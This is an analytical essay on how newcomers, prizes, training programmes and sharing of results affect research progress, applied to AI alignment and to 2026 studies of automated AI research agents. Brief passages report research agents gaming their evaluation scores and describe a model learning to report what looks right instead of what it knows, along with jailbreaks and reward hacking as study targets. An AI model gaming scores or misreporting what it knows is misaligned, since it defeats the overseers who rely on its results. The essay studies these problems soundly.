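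A shortage of jobs is probably a large part of the explanation. Doctoral mathematics departments had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and only 6,147 in 1994–95, so most émigrés who got a research post took one that somebody else would have had. The émigrés' students went on to be more productive than other students at the same institutions, but students whose American advisers worked on Soviet-style subjects lost more productivity than the émigrés' students gained. Journal space and readers' attention were also limited.

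This is good evidence that newcomers can displace the people already in a field, but weaker evidence about λ, because the number of mathematicians who wanted to do research rose while the number of research posts hardly did. Jones's formula has no separate term for posts, and Borjas and Doran quote his 2005 warning that economists had little reason to believe the usual version of the formula was correct.

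In American chemistry, by contrast, émigrés did enlarge their fields. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention*, studied chemists who fled Nazi Germany. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' research fields, compared with the fields of other German chemists. Because émigrés may have chosen promising fields after they arrived, Moser and colleagues also estimated the effect using the fields that dismissed chemists had worked in before 1933, and again found a substantial increase.

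The existing inventors did not become more productive here either. The increase came from new researchers whom the émigrés attracted to their fields, much as happened after the mouse agreements. A likely reason for the difference from mathematics is that chemical companies could hire more inventors when a field looked profitable, whereas universities had a fairly fixed number of chairs. Some of the new inventors may have left other fields, though, so American invention as a whole may have grown by less than 31%.

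Alignment looks more like chemistry as long as its funding grows. If funding levels off, a talented newcomer will increasingly take a post from somebody else, and the field will gain only the difference between their contributions.

### The Polymath project

People can also join a research project without being hired. In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a hard problem together in public. He chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which is about a game like noughts and crosses in many dimensions. According to the theorem, marking any fixed fraction of the squares must complete a line once the board has enough dimensions. Mathematicians already had a proof, but Gowers wanted a more elementary one.

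Anyone could comment, and Gowers asked people to post small, half-formed ideas instead of going away to work on them. After 37 days, 27 people had written roughly 800 substantial comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded. The participants published the proof under the name D. H. J. Polymath.

Progress was even easier to measure in a later Polymath project, which worked on the gaps between prime numbers. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that there are infinitely many pairs of primes less than 70 million apart. Polymath volunteers divided his argument into parts, improved each one, and brought the gap down to 4,680 within months. James Maynard, working alone, then found a different method that reduced it to 600. He joined the volunteers, and together they reached 246. The volunteers were very good at improving an existing argument, but Zhang and Maynard made the two largest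 advances individually.

Other Polymath projects stalled. One in 2010 tried to solve the Erdős discrepancy problem, about patterns that must appear in any infinite sequence of +1s and −1s. It made only partial progress. Terence Tao solved the problem in 2015, using a simplification from the project and a recent result by two other mathematicians. A project on the "hot spots" conjecture, about where the temperature of a heated object peaks in the long run, also ended without a full proof.

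Justin Cranshaw and Aniket Kittur found in 2011 that even in the successful projects, a small share of participants wrote most of the content, although nearly everyone wrote something influential. They also thought strong leadership had been important. Gowers and Tao have both won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and few fields could offer volunteers such accomplished leaders.

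The projects worked best when participants could split up the problem and quickly check each other's steps. Mathematicians can usually tell whether a proposed step is valid, but alignment researchers often can't tell whether a proposed training method would make a future system honest. More participants may therefore produce many more suggestions without getting much closer to an answer.

### Two alignment prizes

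Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried to get such suggestions in early 2022 through a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it knows. For example, a thief might steal a diamond that an AI is guarding and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The AI may know that the diamond is gone. But if its trainers rewarded answers that looked right to them, it may have learned to describe what the camera shows. Entrants had to propose a training method that would produce the honest answer, and ARC looked for a situation in which the method would fail.

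ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. The awards totalled $274,000, or about $1,400 per proposal. ARC's staff wrote that several entries contained ideas new to them. But most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and the staff had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. This duplication corresponds to a λ well below 1. All the entrants started from the same long ARC report, which probably increased the overlap.

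None of the proposals solved the problem, and later alignment methods are hard to trace to particular entries. The prize may still have been worth the money. It got many people to work on a difficult theoretical question, and if 50 independent attempts run into the same obstacle, the obstacle is probably real.

Later in 2022, researchers at New York University and elsewhere launched the Inverse Scaling Prize, whose entries were easier to check. Entrants had to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. The organisers ran each entry on models of different sizes from several companies, so entrants didn't need much computing power of their own.

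The contest received fewer than 100 entries, and 11 won third prizes of $5,000 each. The organisers gave no first or second prizes, so they paid out only about $55,000 of a $250,000 pool. One winning task, called hindsight neglect, gives a model a description of a bet and its outcome, and the model must answer whether taking the bet was a good decision. Larger models more often based their answers on the outcome instead of the odds.

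Other groups reused these tasks quickly. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested all 11 on models trained with about five times as much computation. Performance still got steadily worse with size on only four tasks, and on six it fell and then recovered. In 2023, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 used one of the tasks, hindsight neglect, to show that the new model had reversed the trend. The decline with size was therefore mostly temporary, and the contest let other groups discover this with little effort.

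Prizes seem to work better for collecting things that organisers can test automatically than for theories, though this is based on only two contests, and the theoretical question was much harder. Prizes also rely on unpaid work by losing entrants, which is easy to overlook. If each of ARC's 141 unrewarded proposals took a week, together they took almost three years of work.

### Training programmes and what their outcomes show

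Most deliberate efforts to widen participation in alignment are now training programmes, such as the ARENA course, SPAR's part-time remote projects and MATS's mentoring. MATS publishes the most about its results.

When MATS advertised its summer 2026 programme, it had trained 446 fellows, who had co-authored more than 150 papers. It now reports more than 215 publications with over 17,000 citations, and says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security.

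The summer 2026 package included a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing. If every earlier fellow had received the same, the 150 papers would have cost about $80,000 each. This estimate is rough because earlier stipends differed and it leaves out housing, meals, travel, staff and the mentors' time. It also assigns the full cost to the papers, although the programme mainly aims to produce researchers.

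Selection could explain much of these outcomes. In an unsigned analysis of its admissions data, MATS (2026) reports about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for the summer 2026 programme. A programme that admits one applicant in 18 would have successful alumni even if it taught them nothing. If 60% of the fellows would have ended up in the field anyway, the programme's effect is 15 percentage points instead of 75, or 67 extra people out of 446. That would still be a large contribution to a field with perhaps 620 full-time technical researchers in 2025. If 74% would have joined anyway, the programme would have added about four people.

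Publication records have the same problem. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* lists how many people from each cohort went on to publish. In cohort 6.0, 26 of 42 did (62%), compared with 31 of 33 (94%) in cohort 6.1, which seems to consist of fellows who stayed on for an extension. An extra six months of funded research probably helps people publish, but fellows whose projects are going well are also more likely to want an extension and to get one. Only 12 of the 87 people in cohort 9.0 had a publication, but recent cohorts look worse mainly because they have had less time.

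Statistical adjustment can't remove much of the selection bias, because people with similar applications may differ considerably in research ability. Application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. (The analysis gives the range as "at most ~25%", but its own figures go up to 34%.)

Scores on a coding test predicted who got into MATS but had almost no correlation with how mentors later rated them. MATS takes this as a reason to rely on the test less. But applicants who got in despite low scores probably had other strengths, which would hide the value of coding skill among those admitted. The data also can't show how applicants rejected partly because of low scores would have done.

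In an opt-in survey from 2025, 32 alumni credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Better skills increase what the field can do, but a stronger résumé may only decide which of two equally good applicants gets a job, as it would have in the mathematics departments of the 1990s. A stronger résumé has some value to the field if it helps employers choose the better applicant.

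Comparing applicants just above and just below the MATS admission line would be more convincing. About 63 applicants were on the waiting list in summer 2026. With 60 people in each group and around 70% of them publishing, the margin of error on the difference would be about 16 percentage points, too wide to detect a modest effect. Pooling five cohorts of similar size would reduce it to about 7 points. MATS is moving to three cohorts a year, so this would take less than two years. The comparison would work best if MATS chose at random among applicants it considered equally good. Some of those not admitted would join other programmes, so the result would show how MATS compares with the alternatives rather than with no programme.

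### Shortages of computing power, reviewers and mentors

Many people already want to join the field. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, applications to MATS rose roughly 20-fold in three years. When places are limited, an extra applicant helps only by giving the programme more choice, and that benefit is small if applications are a poor guide to who will be a good researcher. The field would gain more from being able to take more people.

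A shortage of computing power may limit how much new participants speed up a field. For the 12 weeks of its winter 2027 programme, MATS offers each fellow a stipend of $19,200 and a computing budget of $24,000, so a fellow's experiments can now cost more than the stipend. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for a high-end graphics card, that budget would keep about six cards running continuously. This is enough to fine-tune and study small open models, as many of the emergent misalignment groups did, but far too little to train a frontier model. MATS's computing budget for technical tracks can be twice that for other tracks, so the shortage matters less for newcomers who work on policy.

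Transformer reports that access to computing varies within companies and that some employees have little more than academics do. A company's safety team could therefore hire ten more people and get little extra research from them if the whole team had to share the same machines.

Reviewers are also scarce. Reviewing papers is difficult and unpaid, and the magazine Transformer describes overworked machine learning academics who hand the job to ChatGPT. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told the magazine that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Authors can avoid this wait by posting their work online, but then readers have to find the mistakes. Prizes need reviewers too, and if ARC's staff spent two hours on each of the 197 proposals, the contest took about ten weeks of one researcher's full-time work.

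Poor review makes duplication more likely, because a good reviewer would notice that a method already exists. The publication Transformer reports complaints from language researchers that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability tend to reinvent known methods and don't engage much with mainstream academic venues. If this is common, newcomers contribute less new work than their number suggests. A mentor who knows the older literature could prevent some of this duplication in a single conversation. AI agents doing alignment research would need the same checking, and they could produce work much faster than newcomers.

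The most discussed shortage is of mentors. In winter 2023–24, MATS had 63 scholars and 20 mentors. For the next two programmes, it had 1,331 applicants and 54 potential mentors. Staff said that money wasn't the bottleneck for their current plans. They called mentors "clearly a limiting constraint" in AI governance, where MATS wanted to expand. They had contacted 25 governance researchers, and seven more had expressed interest.

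The shortage may have eased since then. The 2026 analysis describes a typical cohort as about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, which is twice as many fellows and five times as many mentors as in winter 2023–24. However, several mentors may now share one group of fellows, so the ratio is a poor measure of how much attention each fellow gets. MATS also employs research managers, who keep projects on track and report to the mentors, so that mentors can focus on the research.

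Mentoring can quickly add more research than it displaces if it brings in people who would not otherwise have entered the field. Suppose a mentor spends a fifth of her time for three months on three trainees, which reduces her yearly output by 5%. If one of them then does half as much research as she does, he makes up for her lost work in about five weeks. If all three would have entered the field anyway, her mentoring adds much less. It therefore matters a great deal whether the programmes' good outcomes come from training or selection.

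Mentors also influence what newcomers work on. In winter 2023–24, 44% of the research by MATS scholars was on interpretability, and MATS planned to reduce this to 35% the following summer, based partly on which mentors were available. Many of the newcomers to mouse research brought new topics, whereas a MATS fellow joins a mentor's existing agenda. Joining an existing agenda is a sensible way to learn and probably makes the fellow more likely to produce something useful within three months, but it also means a programme can add a hundred people to the field without adding many new approaches.

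## Can early or wide sharing narrow the search?

Sharing results, like placing newcomers on existing projects, can reduce a field's search diversity, meaning the number of distinct approaches it is trying at one time. If the first published test of a method goes badly, other groups may drop the method before anyone has tested it properly, and if the test goes well, they may drop everything else.

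A plain count of approaches is misleading when nearly everyone uses the same one. Ecologists have this problem when they count species, and one of their standard formulas gives rare species less weight. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of groups using each approach, the effective number of approaches is

1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

If ten groups split evenly between two approaches, this number is 2. If nine use one approach and one uses the other, it is 1 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2.

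Diversity is useful because nobody knows in advance which approach will work. Suppose each one has a 20% chance, independent of the others. If ten groups all pursue the same approach, the chance of success is 20%, but if they spread out over five, the chance that at least one works is 67%. However, a community can also be too diverse, because some approaches need a lot of effort before they show any promise. If each needs five groups, the field can only try two of them properly, and the chance that at least one works is 36%.

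### Zollman's model of a research community

The best-known argument that sharing can do harm comes from the philosopher Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), which adapts a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In the model, researchers choose between a known method, which succeeds half the time, and a new one whose success rate they don't know. In each round, every researcher uses the method they currently think is better, then updates their beliefs about the new method based on their own results and their contacts' results.

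Researchers learn nothing about the new method by using the known one. If they all give up on the new method, they get no more evidence about it, so they never go back to it, even if it was better.

In a 2010 version of the model, each researcher's belief about the new method is a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*). The numbers *a* and *b* work roughly like past successes and failures, and the researcher's estimate of the success rate is *a* / (*a* + *b*). After *s* successes in *n* further trials, the estimate becomes

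(*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

Suppose ten researchers all start with a Beta(2, 1) prior, so they estimate that the new method succeeds 67% of the time, when it actually succeeds slightly more than half the time. One of them finishes an experiment first and reports 1 success in 4 trials. Anyone who sees this result lowers their estimate to 3/7, or 43%, and goes back to the known method. If all ten see it, testing stops for good, but if only the person who ran the experiment sees it, the other nine keep testing.

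Normally the others would have results too. Suppose each of the ten runs four trials, the true success rate is 50.1%, and everybody sees all 40 outcomes. All ten quit if there are fewer than 20 successes, which has a 43% chance of happening. Now put the researchers in a ring, where each sees only their results and those of two neighbours. Each quits after seeing 5 or fewer successes in 12 trials, which has a probability of about 38%. But since three people see each result, all ten can quit only if the whole group had 16 successes or fewer, and the chance of that is about 13%. The ring barely improves anyone's judgement, but it makes all ten much less likely to wrongly quit in the same round.

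Zollman compared the ring with the wheel, which is a ring with one member whom everyone can see, and the complete network, in which everyone sees everyone. He simulated each network 10,000 times. Researchers in the ring settled on the better method most often, followed by those in the wheel and then those in the complete network. The complete network was the fastest and the ring the slowest. He also tested every possible network of three to six researchers, and those with fewer links were generally slower but more accurate.

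The danger arises only when the new method is better than the known one. If the known method is better, the group always finds out eventually, because people keep testing the new one until they have seen enough evidence to stop.

Something like this happened in medicine. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Most researchers then abandoned the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers and worked on stomach acid instead. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall eventually received a Nobel Prize for showing that the bacteria cause most ulcers. Palmer's study might have done less damage if fewer people had read it. But it may not have been the only cause of the delay, because antacids relieved patients' symptoms,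 which gave researchers another reason to prefer the acid theory.

### How often would less sharing help?

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with a wider range of settings. Zollman had mostly assumed that the new method succeeds 50.1% of the time. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage in accuracy fell below two percentage points at a success rate of 51% and disappeared at 52.5%.

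Distinguishing a success rate of 50.1% from one of 50% by two standard errors takes about a million trials, while distinguishing 52.5% from 50% takes only about 1,600. Ten researchers produce up to 10,000 trials in a round. If the methods differ by 2.5 percentage points, one round of shared results will usually show which is better, so an unlucky streak has little chance of misleading anyone. If they differ by 0.1 points, the group may need a hundred rounds, and an unlucky streak in any of the early ones can mislead it.

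The ring's advantage was also greater when researchers ran fewer trials per round, and smaller when there were more researchers. With 100 researchers and the original success rate of 50.1%, the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them. But the complete network took 20 rounds on average, and the ring took 1,977. If a round took two months, the complete network would need a little over three years and the ring about 330. A field that expects dangerous AI systems within a few years would be foolish to accept that delay to gain less than one percentage point of accuracy.

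Rosenstock and colleagues never found a setting in this model where the complete network was more accurate than the ring, so their results limit Zollman's finding without reversing it. But they point to related models where more contact does help. In one by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, researchers sometimes try the method they think is worse. The ring does better when they do this 5% of the time, but the complete network does better at 35%. More contact also helps when some members are biased and only want to persuade the others. That could matter in alignment, where a company may have a commercial interest in showing that its safety method works.

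Researchers can also guard against unlucky results without hiding them. They can require more evidence before abandoning a method, or include some people who are hard to persuade. Suppose a researcher starts with Beta(20, 10) instead of Beta(2, 1). Her estimate is still 67%, but 1 success in 4 trials lowers it only to 62%, so she keeps testing. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer remedies like these because everyone can still use all the data.

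Stubbornness can also prevent agreement. In the 2010 simulations, communities that were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree on either method within 10,000 rounds. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, likewise note that whatever keeps researchers on different paths can also stop them from agreeing on a successful theory soon enough. The aim is for researchers to pursue different paths until the evidence is good, and then agree.

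Alignment has some of the features that make the problem worse, since only a few groups work on any one question and many experiments are small. But unlike in Zollman's model, a method that has lost its supporters may still get tested as a baseline, because alignment researchers often compare a new method with an old one in the same paper.

Sparse autoencoders are a useful test case. Work on the method continued after Google DeepMind reported disappointing results, but it would have stopped if everyone had reacted as the simulated researchers do. Some smaller groups may still have given up without leaving a record.

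### Copying other people's solutions

In Zollman's model, researchers choose between two methods, but a real project involves many choices that depend on each other. Suppose a lie detector scores 70 out of 100. Changing its training data lowers the score to 60, and so does reading a different layer of the AI model, but making both changes raises it to 90. A researcher who makes one change at a time and keeps only improvements will never get past 70. Researchers who study such problems picture the possible designs as a landscape where height represents quality, and call the 70-point detector a local peak.

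David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups searching this kind of landscape in 2007. Each solution consisted of 20 yes-or-no choices, which gives about a million possibilities. In each round, each simulated person copied the best solution among their contacts if it beat their own. Otherwise, they changed one of their own choices at random and kept the change if it helped. Groups in which everyone could see everyone improved fastest at first, but their members soon all reached the same local peak. Poorly connected groups improved more slowly but ended up with better solutions, because different parts of the group had time to climb different peaks.

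Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, argue that this result depends on whether people copy their contacts or collaborate with them. In their simulations, 16 agents have different skills, so each can see some improvements that others miss. Agents that copy switch to a contact's solution, while agents that collaborate keep their own and learn what improvements their contacts would see for it. In the lie detector example, a colleague who knows about training data might notice that the two changes work well together.

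On a landscape with many peaks, when agents in a fully connected group only copied each other, their best solution was worse than the best they found working alone. Copying still raised the average, because weaker members could adopt stronger members' solutions. A line, in which each agent saw only its immediate neighbours, did better than the fully connected network when agents only copied, but worse when they only collaborated. Groups that collaborated first and copied later could get most of the benefit of both.

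This is a plausible explanation for why research on networks has produced such different results. But the simulated agents always know exactly how good each visible solution is, whereas a real colleague's suggestion may be wrong. Checking a suggestion takes time, and a researcher with 15 collaborators may get more suggestions than she can test.

### Experiments with people

People don't copy as predictably as simulated agents do. Mason and Watts (*Collaborative learning in networks*, 2012) ran 256 web experiments with groups of 16. Players searched a map for hidden oil, and each could see where a few others had drilled and how much they had found. The map had features that were expected to favour networks that spread information slowly, but groups in faster networks did better.

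One reason is that the players decided when to copy and when to explore, and the network affected those decisions. The game also lasted only 15 rounds, and players earned points in every round. Fast networks do well early in Lazer and Friedman's simulations too, so a short game that rewards quick success should favour them. In research, a wrong method does little harm if somebody drops it before people rely on it, and the quality of the final answer matters more than early success.

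Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, found the opposite. They organised 16 competitions in which data scientists tried to improve statistical models while seeing some of each other's work. Groups whose networks spread information more slowly consistently found better solutions, whether judged by their average or their best. This task is much closer to alignment research than searching for oil on a map. But participants adopted a solution only if it was better than their current one, which is very close to the rule in Lazer and Friedman's simulations. Scientists, by contrast, sometimes accept worse results for months because they expect an approach to work better later.

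How group members copy each other can change which network works best. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?* (2016), well-connected groups do better when members adopt the most common solution, while poorly connected groups do better when members copy whoever has the best one. This makes sense because several people must adopt a new solution before it becomes common, which gives the group more time to explore.

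These studies mostly changed who could see whose work, while Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer (2018) changed when people could see it. They asked groups of three to find the shortest route through a set of cities (a travelling salesperson problem). In some groups, members saw each other's routes in every round, in others they saw them in every third round, and in the rest they never did.

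The groups with no contact often found the best route, but their average was poor because weaker members had nobody to learn from. With constant contact, the average was higher but fewer groups found the best route. The groups with occasional contact did well on both measures. Their members had time to try their own ideas, so they had different solutions to learn from when they saw each other's work again. Even the strongest members could improve by borrowing from the weaker ones.

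This is encouraging because a research community can take breaks from sharing much more easily than it can rearrange itself into a ring. But the experiment used a small puzzle where anyone can see which of two routes is shorter. Seeing each other's work would probably have helped the members less if they couldn't tell good routes from bad ones.

### A contest with early and late disclosure

Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani (2015) tested the timing of disclosure by randomly assigning programmers to different rules in a contest to solve a real research problem in computational biology. Under intermediate disclosure, entrants could see and reuse one another's code during the contest. Under final disclosure, they could see it only afterwards. The organisers scored every entry automatically, so entrants knew how well a piece of code had performed.

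Under intermediate disclosure, fewer people took part actively and they put in less effort, which makes sense when a rival can submit an improved version of your best idea the next day. Entrants also tried a narrower range of approaches, because many built on code that had already scored well. Their solutions still tended to be better, because early disclosure made their effort more productive, which in this contest more than made up for the lower effort and variety.

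So a narrower search isn't necessarily worse. If people can reliably identify the best approach early, concentrating on it saves effort they would otherwise spend on inferior ones. The risk is that they settle on an early leader that beats similar approaches but is worse than a very different one. A single contest can't show how often that happens, and this one suited early disclosure because it had a reliable score and gave people only a short time to work.

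Sharing a tool can widen a search even if sharing a leading solution narrows it, which may explain why the contest seems to contradict the mouse study. Greater openness brought newcomers and new topics to research with DuPont's mice, which biologists could use as tools for many different purposes. The programmers in the contest were all trying to get the highest score on one problem, so seeing the leader's code gave them a strong reason to imitate it.

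The effect on participation may also be weaker in alignment. When someone else improves on her idea, a researcher who wants the field to succeed loses less than a programmer competing for a prize. But alignment researchers also compete for jobs and publications, so requiring them to disclose half-finished work could still discourage some from taking part.

### Which problems favour early sharing?

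Early sharing works best when people can quickly check a result and build on it, as the Polymath volunteers did with prime gaps. In alignment, the closest equivalent is engineering work, such as reducing the compute needed to train a sparse autoencoder without losing accuracy. In *Multidisciplinary learning through collective performance favors decentralization*, Meluso and Hébert-Dufresne (2023) similarly found that teams with more interaction did better at refining their work, while teams with less did better at innovating, though the differences were modest.

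Working separately first makes more sense when several approaches look plausible and early results are a poor guide to which will work best. Detecting deception in future models is a good example. A detector may do very well on models that researchers have trained to lie but fail on a model that learned to deceive by itself. If everyone else follows the first group to report a high score, the field could spend a year improving a detector that works only on models trained to lie.

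But working separately doesn't guarantee variety. Entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest worked separately and still sent in many similar proposals. Three groups with different training and assumptions could talk every week and remain more diverse than three isolated groups of recent graduates from the same course. A funder who wants variety should therefore consider who is working on a problem as well as when they share results.

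Whether sharing narrows the search also depends on what people share. Groups should report faults in a testing tool immediately, because this prevents duplicated work without pushing anyone towards a particular approach. The same usually applies to datasets and software, although a shared test can narrow a field if everyone optimises for it. Sharing an early ranking of methods is riskier, because it can lead people to abandon the low-ranked ones.

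Suppose a funder pays three groups to look for better ways to detect deception. They could agree on the test data, work separately for six weeks and then compare all their results, including what failed. They would still need to report errors in the data immediately. If one group found in the first week that many of the labels were wrong and said nothing, the other two might waste ten weeks between them. The six-week delay is worthwhile if it prevents all three from settling on the same weak method, but not if the best method is already obvious.

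Groups that already publish everything would find it easier to follow Rosenstock and her colleagues' advice and keep some people working on an approach that others have dropped. A funder could pay one group to continue for a year and publish its results as usual. If the approach is bad, most of that money will have gone on confirming it, but if the early results were just unlucky, that group may be the only one still able to find out.

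## What happened when automated alignment researchers shared their findings?

Two Anthropic studies from 2026 started identical teams of automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments, on the same problem and changed a single rule between teams. Nobody can do this with the field itself. The studies are the closest thing to a direct experiment on sharing in alignment research, although only one small part of the second study compares a team that could share its findings with a team that couldn't.

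### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). People may one day have to train AI systems whose work they can't judge reliably. To simulate this, researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one and see how far it can outperform the weaker model. Here the weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong model 4 billion, and the main task was to pick the better of two chatbot answers.

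The score is called performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (trained student − weak teacher) / (best possible student − weak teacher)

The best possible student is the same strong model trained on the correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the best possible student 80%, and the student trained on the teacher's labels 75%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

Each agent worked in an isolated computing environment but could post findings to a shared forum, exchange code through a common store, and send predictions to a server for scoring. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.97. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

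This comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage. The two people worked for a week, or 112 hours at eight hours a day, and they were adjusting existing methods rather than looking for new ones. The agents could also check their score on the test data as often as they liked, so they may have partly fitted their methods to it. Such fitting can't explain the whole gap, though. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method also reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which the agents had used to develop it.

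None of this shows that the forum helped, because every team had one. Wen and colleagues varied where the agents started. In one team of nine, each agent got a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Another team of nine got no directions. The directed team progressed faster and finished with a higher score. The undirected team soon settled on a few ideas, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. That team still scored a little under 0.7, almost three times the humans' score.

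### How the researchers measured variety

To follow the variety of ideas, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort each agent's current idea into one of eleven families of methods. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the result. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of agents working in each family, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

Suppose four of eight agents work on self-training, two on data filtering and two on combining several models. The shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so

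*H* = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits

The entropy would be 0 if all eight worked on self-training and 3 if each chose a different family. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of approaches, which is 2.8 in this example.

Entropy fell quickly in the undirected team and stayed much higher in the directed one. The forum may have contributed to the drop, since agents that read each other's results can copy them. But during development, the researchers had asked Claude to write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and that pool was heavily skewed towards self-training too. So nine copies of one model would probably have converged to some extent without any contact. In Zollman's model, by contrast, researchers converge because they all see the same unlucky results.

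The difference in scores is less certain than the difference in variety, because there was only one team of each kind. A single agent that happened to find a very good method early could have raised its whole team's score.

### What the agents shared, and how

The development runs also compared three ways of giving agents access to each other's findings. In the first, agents searched a database by keyword. In the second, they queried a remote service meant to allow more thorough searching. In the third, the system copied every finding into each agent's workspace, where the agent could browse the files.

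Full local copies worked best. The remote service was meant to improve on keyword search, but agents mostly sent it keyword-like queries. With local copies, an agent could come across a useful result it wouldn't have known to look for. The researchers saw this pattern over many development runs but didn't test it at full scale, so it is a useful hint for people who build such systems rather than an established result.

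Agents may not need to talk much if they share good records. *AutoScientists* (2026) introduced a system in which teams of agents improve a small language model. In one test, the agents worked without discussion but could still see the best result so far, a list of dead ends and a log of experiments. Their final error was slightly higher, at 0.9814 compared with 0.9777 for the full system. The full system also ran more experiments (71 compared with 50), which could account for some of the difference.

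A finding that spreads easily within a team may still be of little use elsewhere. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was 0.5 points, within the margin of noise. They tried only this method, which wasn't the best one and had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment. It depended on the base model having fairly clear preferences between answers, and those preferences were too weak on the production data.

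### Five agents with and without a forum

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reported on teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents that worked on a wider set of problems. Each team tried to fix one of ten known failures in a small open model, such as sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) or compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). Before a team started, four other agents surveyed the research literature. The five then proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes at a time, and posted their results and code to a forum with a leaderboard.

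A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The researchers combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which rewards methods that help on all of them. A method that closes 40% of the gap on one test and 10% on another scores √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20%, and a method that leaves any test unimproved scores zero. The best methods' scores ranged from 26% on sycophancy to 96% on reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is measured. In both Anthropic studies, some runs gamed the score, and the researchers disqualified the cases they caught.

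In the experiment closest to a test of spillovers, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the system in four sycophancy runs and compared the best score among the first 150 methods in each run.

| Forum | Internet | Literature review | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 17.1% |
| Yes | No | Yes, prepared beforehand | 29.4% |
| Yes | No | No | 20.7% |

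The score was 6.2 percentage points lower without the forum and 8.7 points lower without the literature review. The two comparisons have different baselines because agents in the literature review test had to work without internet access. Otherwise, agents without the review could have found the same papers online.

The results are weak evidence that spillovers from teammates and from outsiders' published work both matter. The comparison used only one run per condition, and when the researchers repeated a condition, its scores varied by more than the gaps in the table. Removing the internet while keeping a review raised the score by 6.1 points, almost as much as removing the forum lowered it. Losing the internet is unlikely to have helped that much, so the forum's apparent benefit could also be chance.

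More runs would settle the question fairly cheaply. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of 8 points (an invented figure), a gap of 6.2 points would exceed two standard errors after about 14 runs with the forum and 14 without. An agent costs roughly $4 an hour in model fees and a run lasts at most 48 hours, so 28 runs with five agents each would cost at most about $27,000, plus the cost of the graphics cards.

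Agents on the no-forum team may also have been able to share information through the literature survey. In the main system, agents could add entries to this shared survey during a run, and the researchers describe removing only the forum, the leaderboard and the tools for using them. If agents did pass information through the survey, the comparison would understate the benefit of sharing.

The agents' methods are clearer evidence that published research helped. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a technique that Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2023. Anthropic notes in its summary of the August study that the agents mostly converged on methods already favoured in the literature. This is a large spillover from human researchers to AI agents, but it also meant that the agents explored little else.

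### Why did variety help in April but not in August?

In August, broad searches did not have better results. Across the ten problems, the variety of ideas stayed roughly flat or fell slightly while scores kept rising. On average, a team reached about 80% of its final score in the first quarter of its run. This pattern alone is weak evidence about whether variety is useful, because most searches make their easiest gains early. A better test is to give some teams more variety than others.

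Chen and colleagues did this for jailbreaks, using training ideas from experienced human safety researchers. Some teams of five agents got a different human idea for each agent, some got one idea to share, and some got none. With seven runs of each type, this is much better evidence than the forum comparison. The three types of team performed about equally well, with the teams without human ideas slightly ahead. In a separate comparison across seven problems, there was also no clear difference between 30 runs with a single human idea and 30 without.

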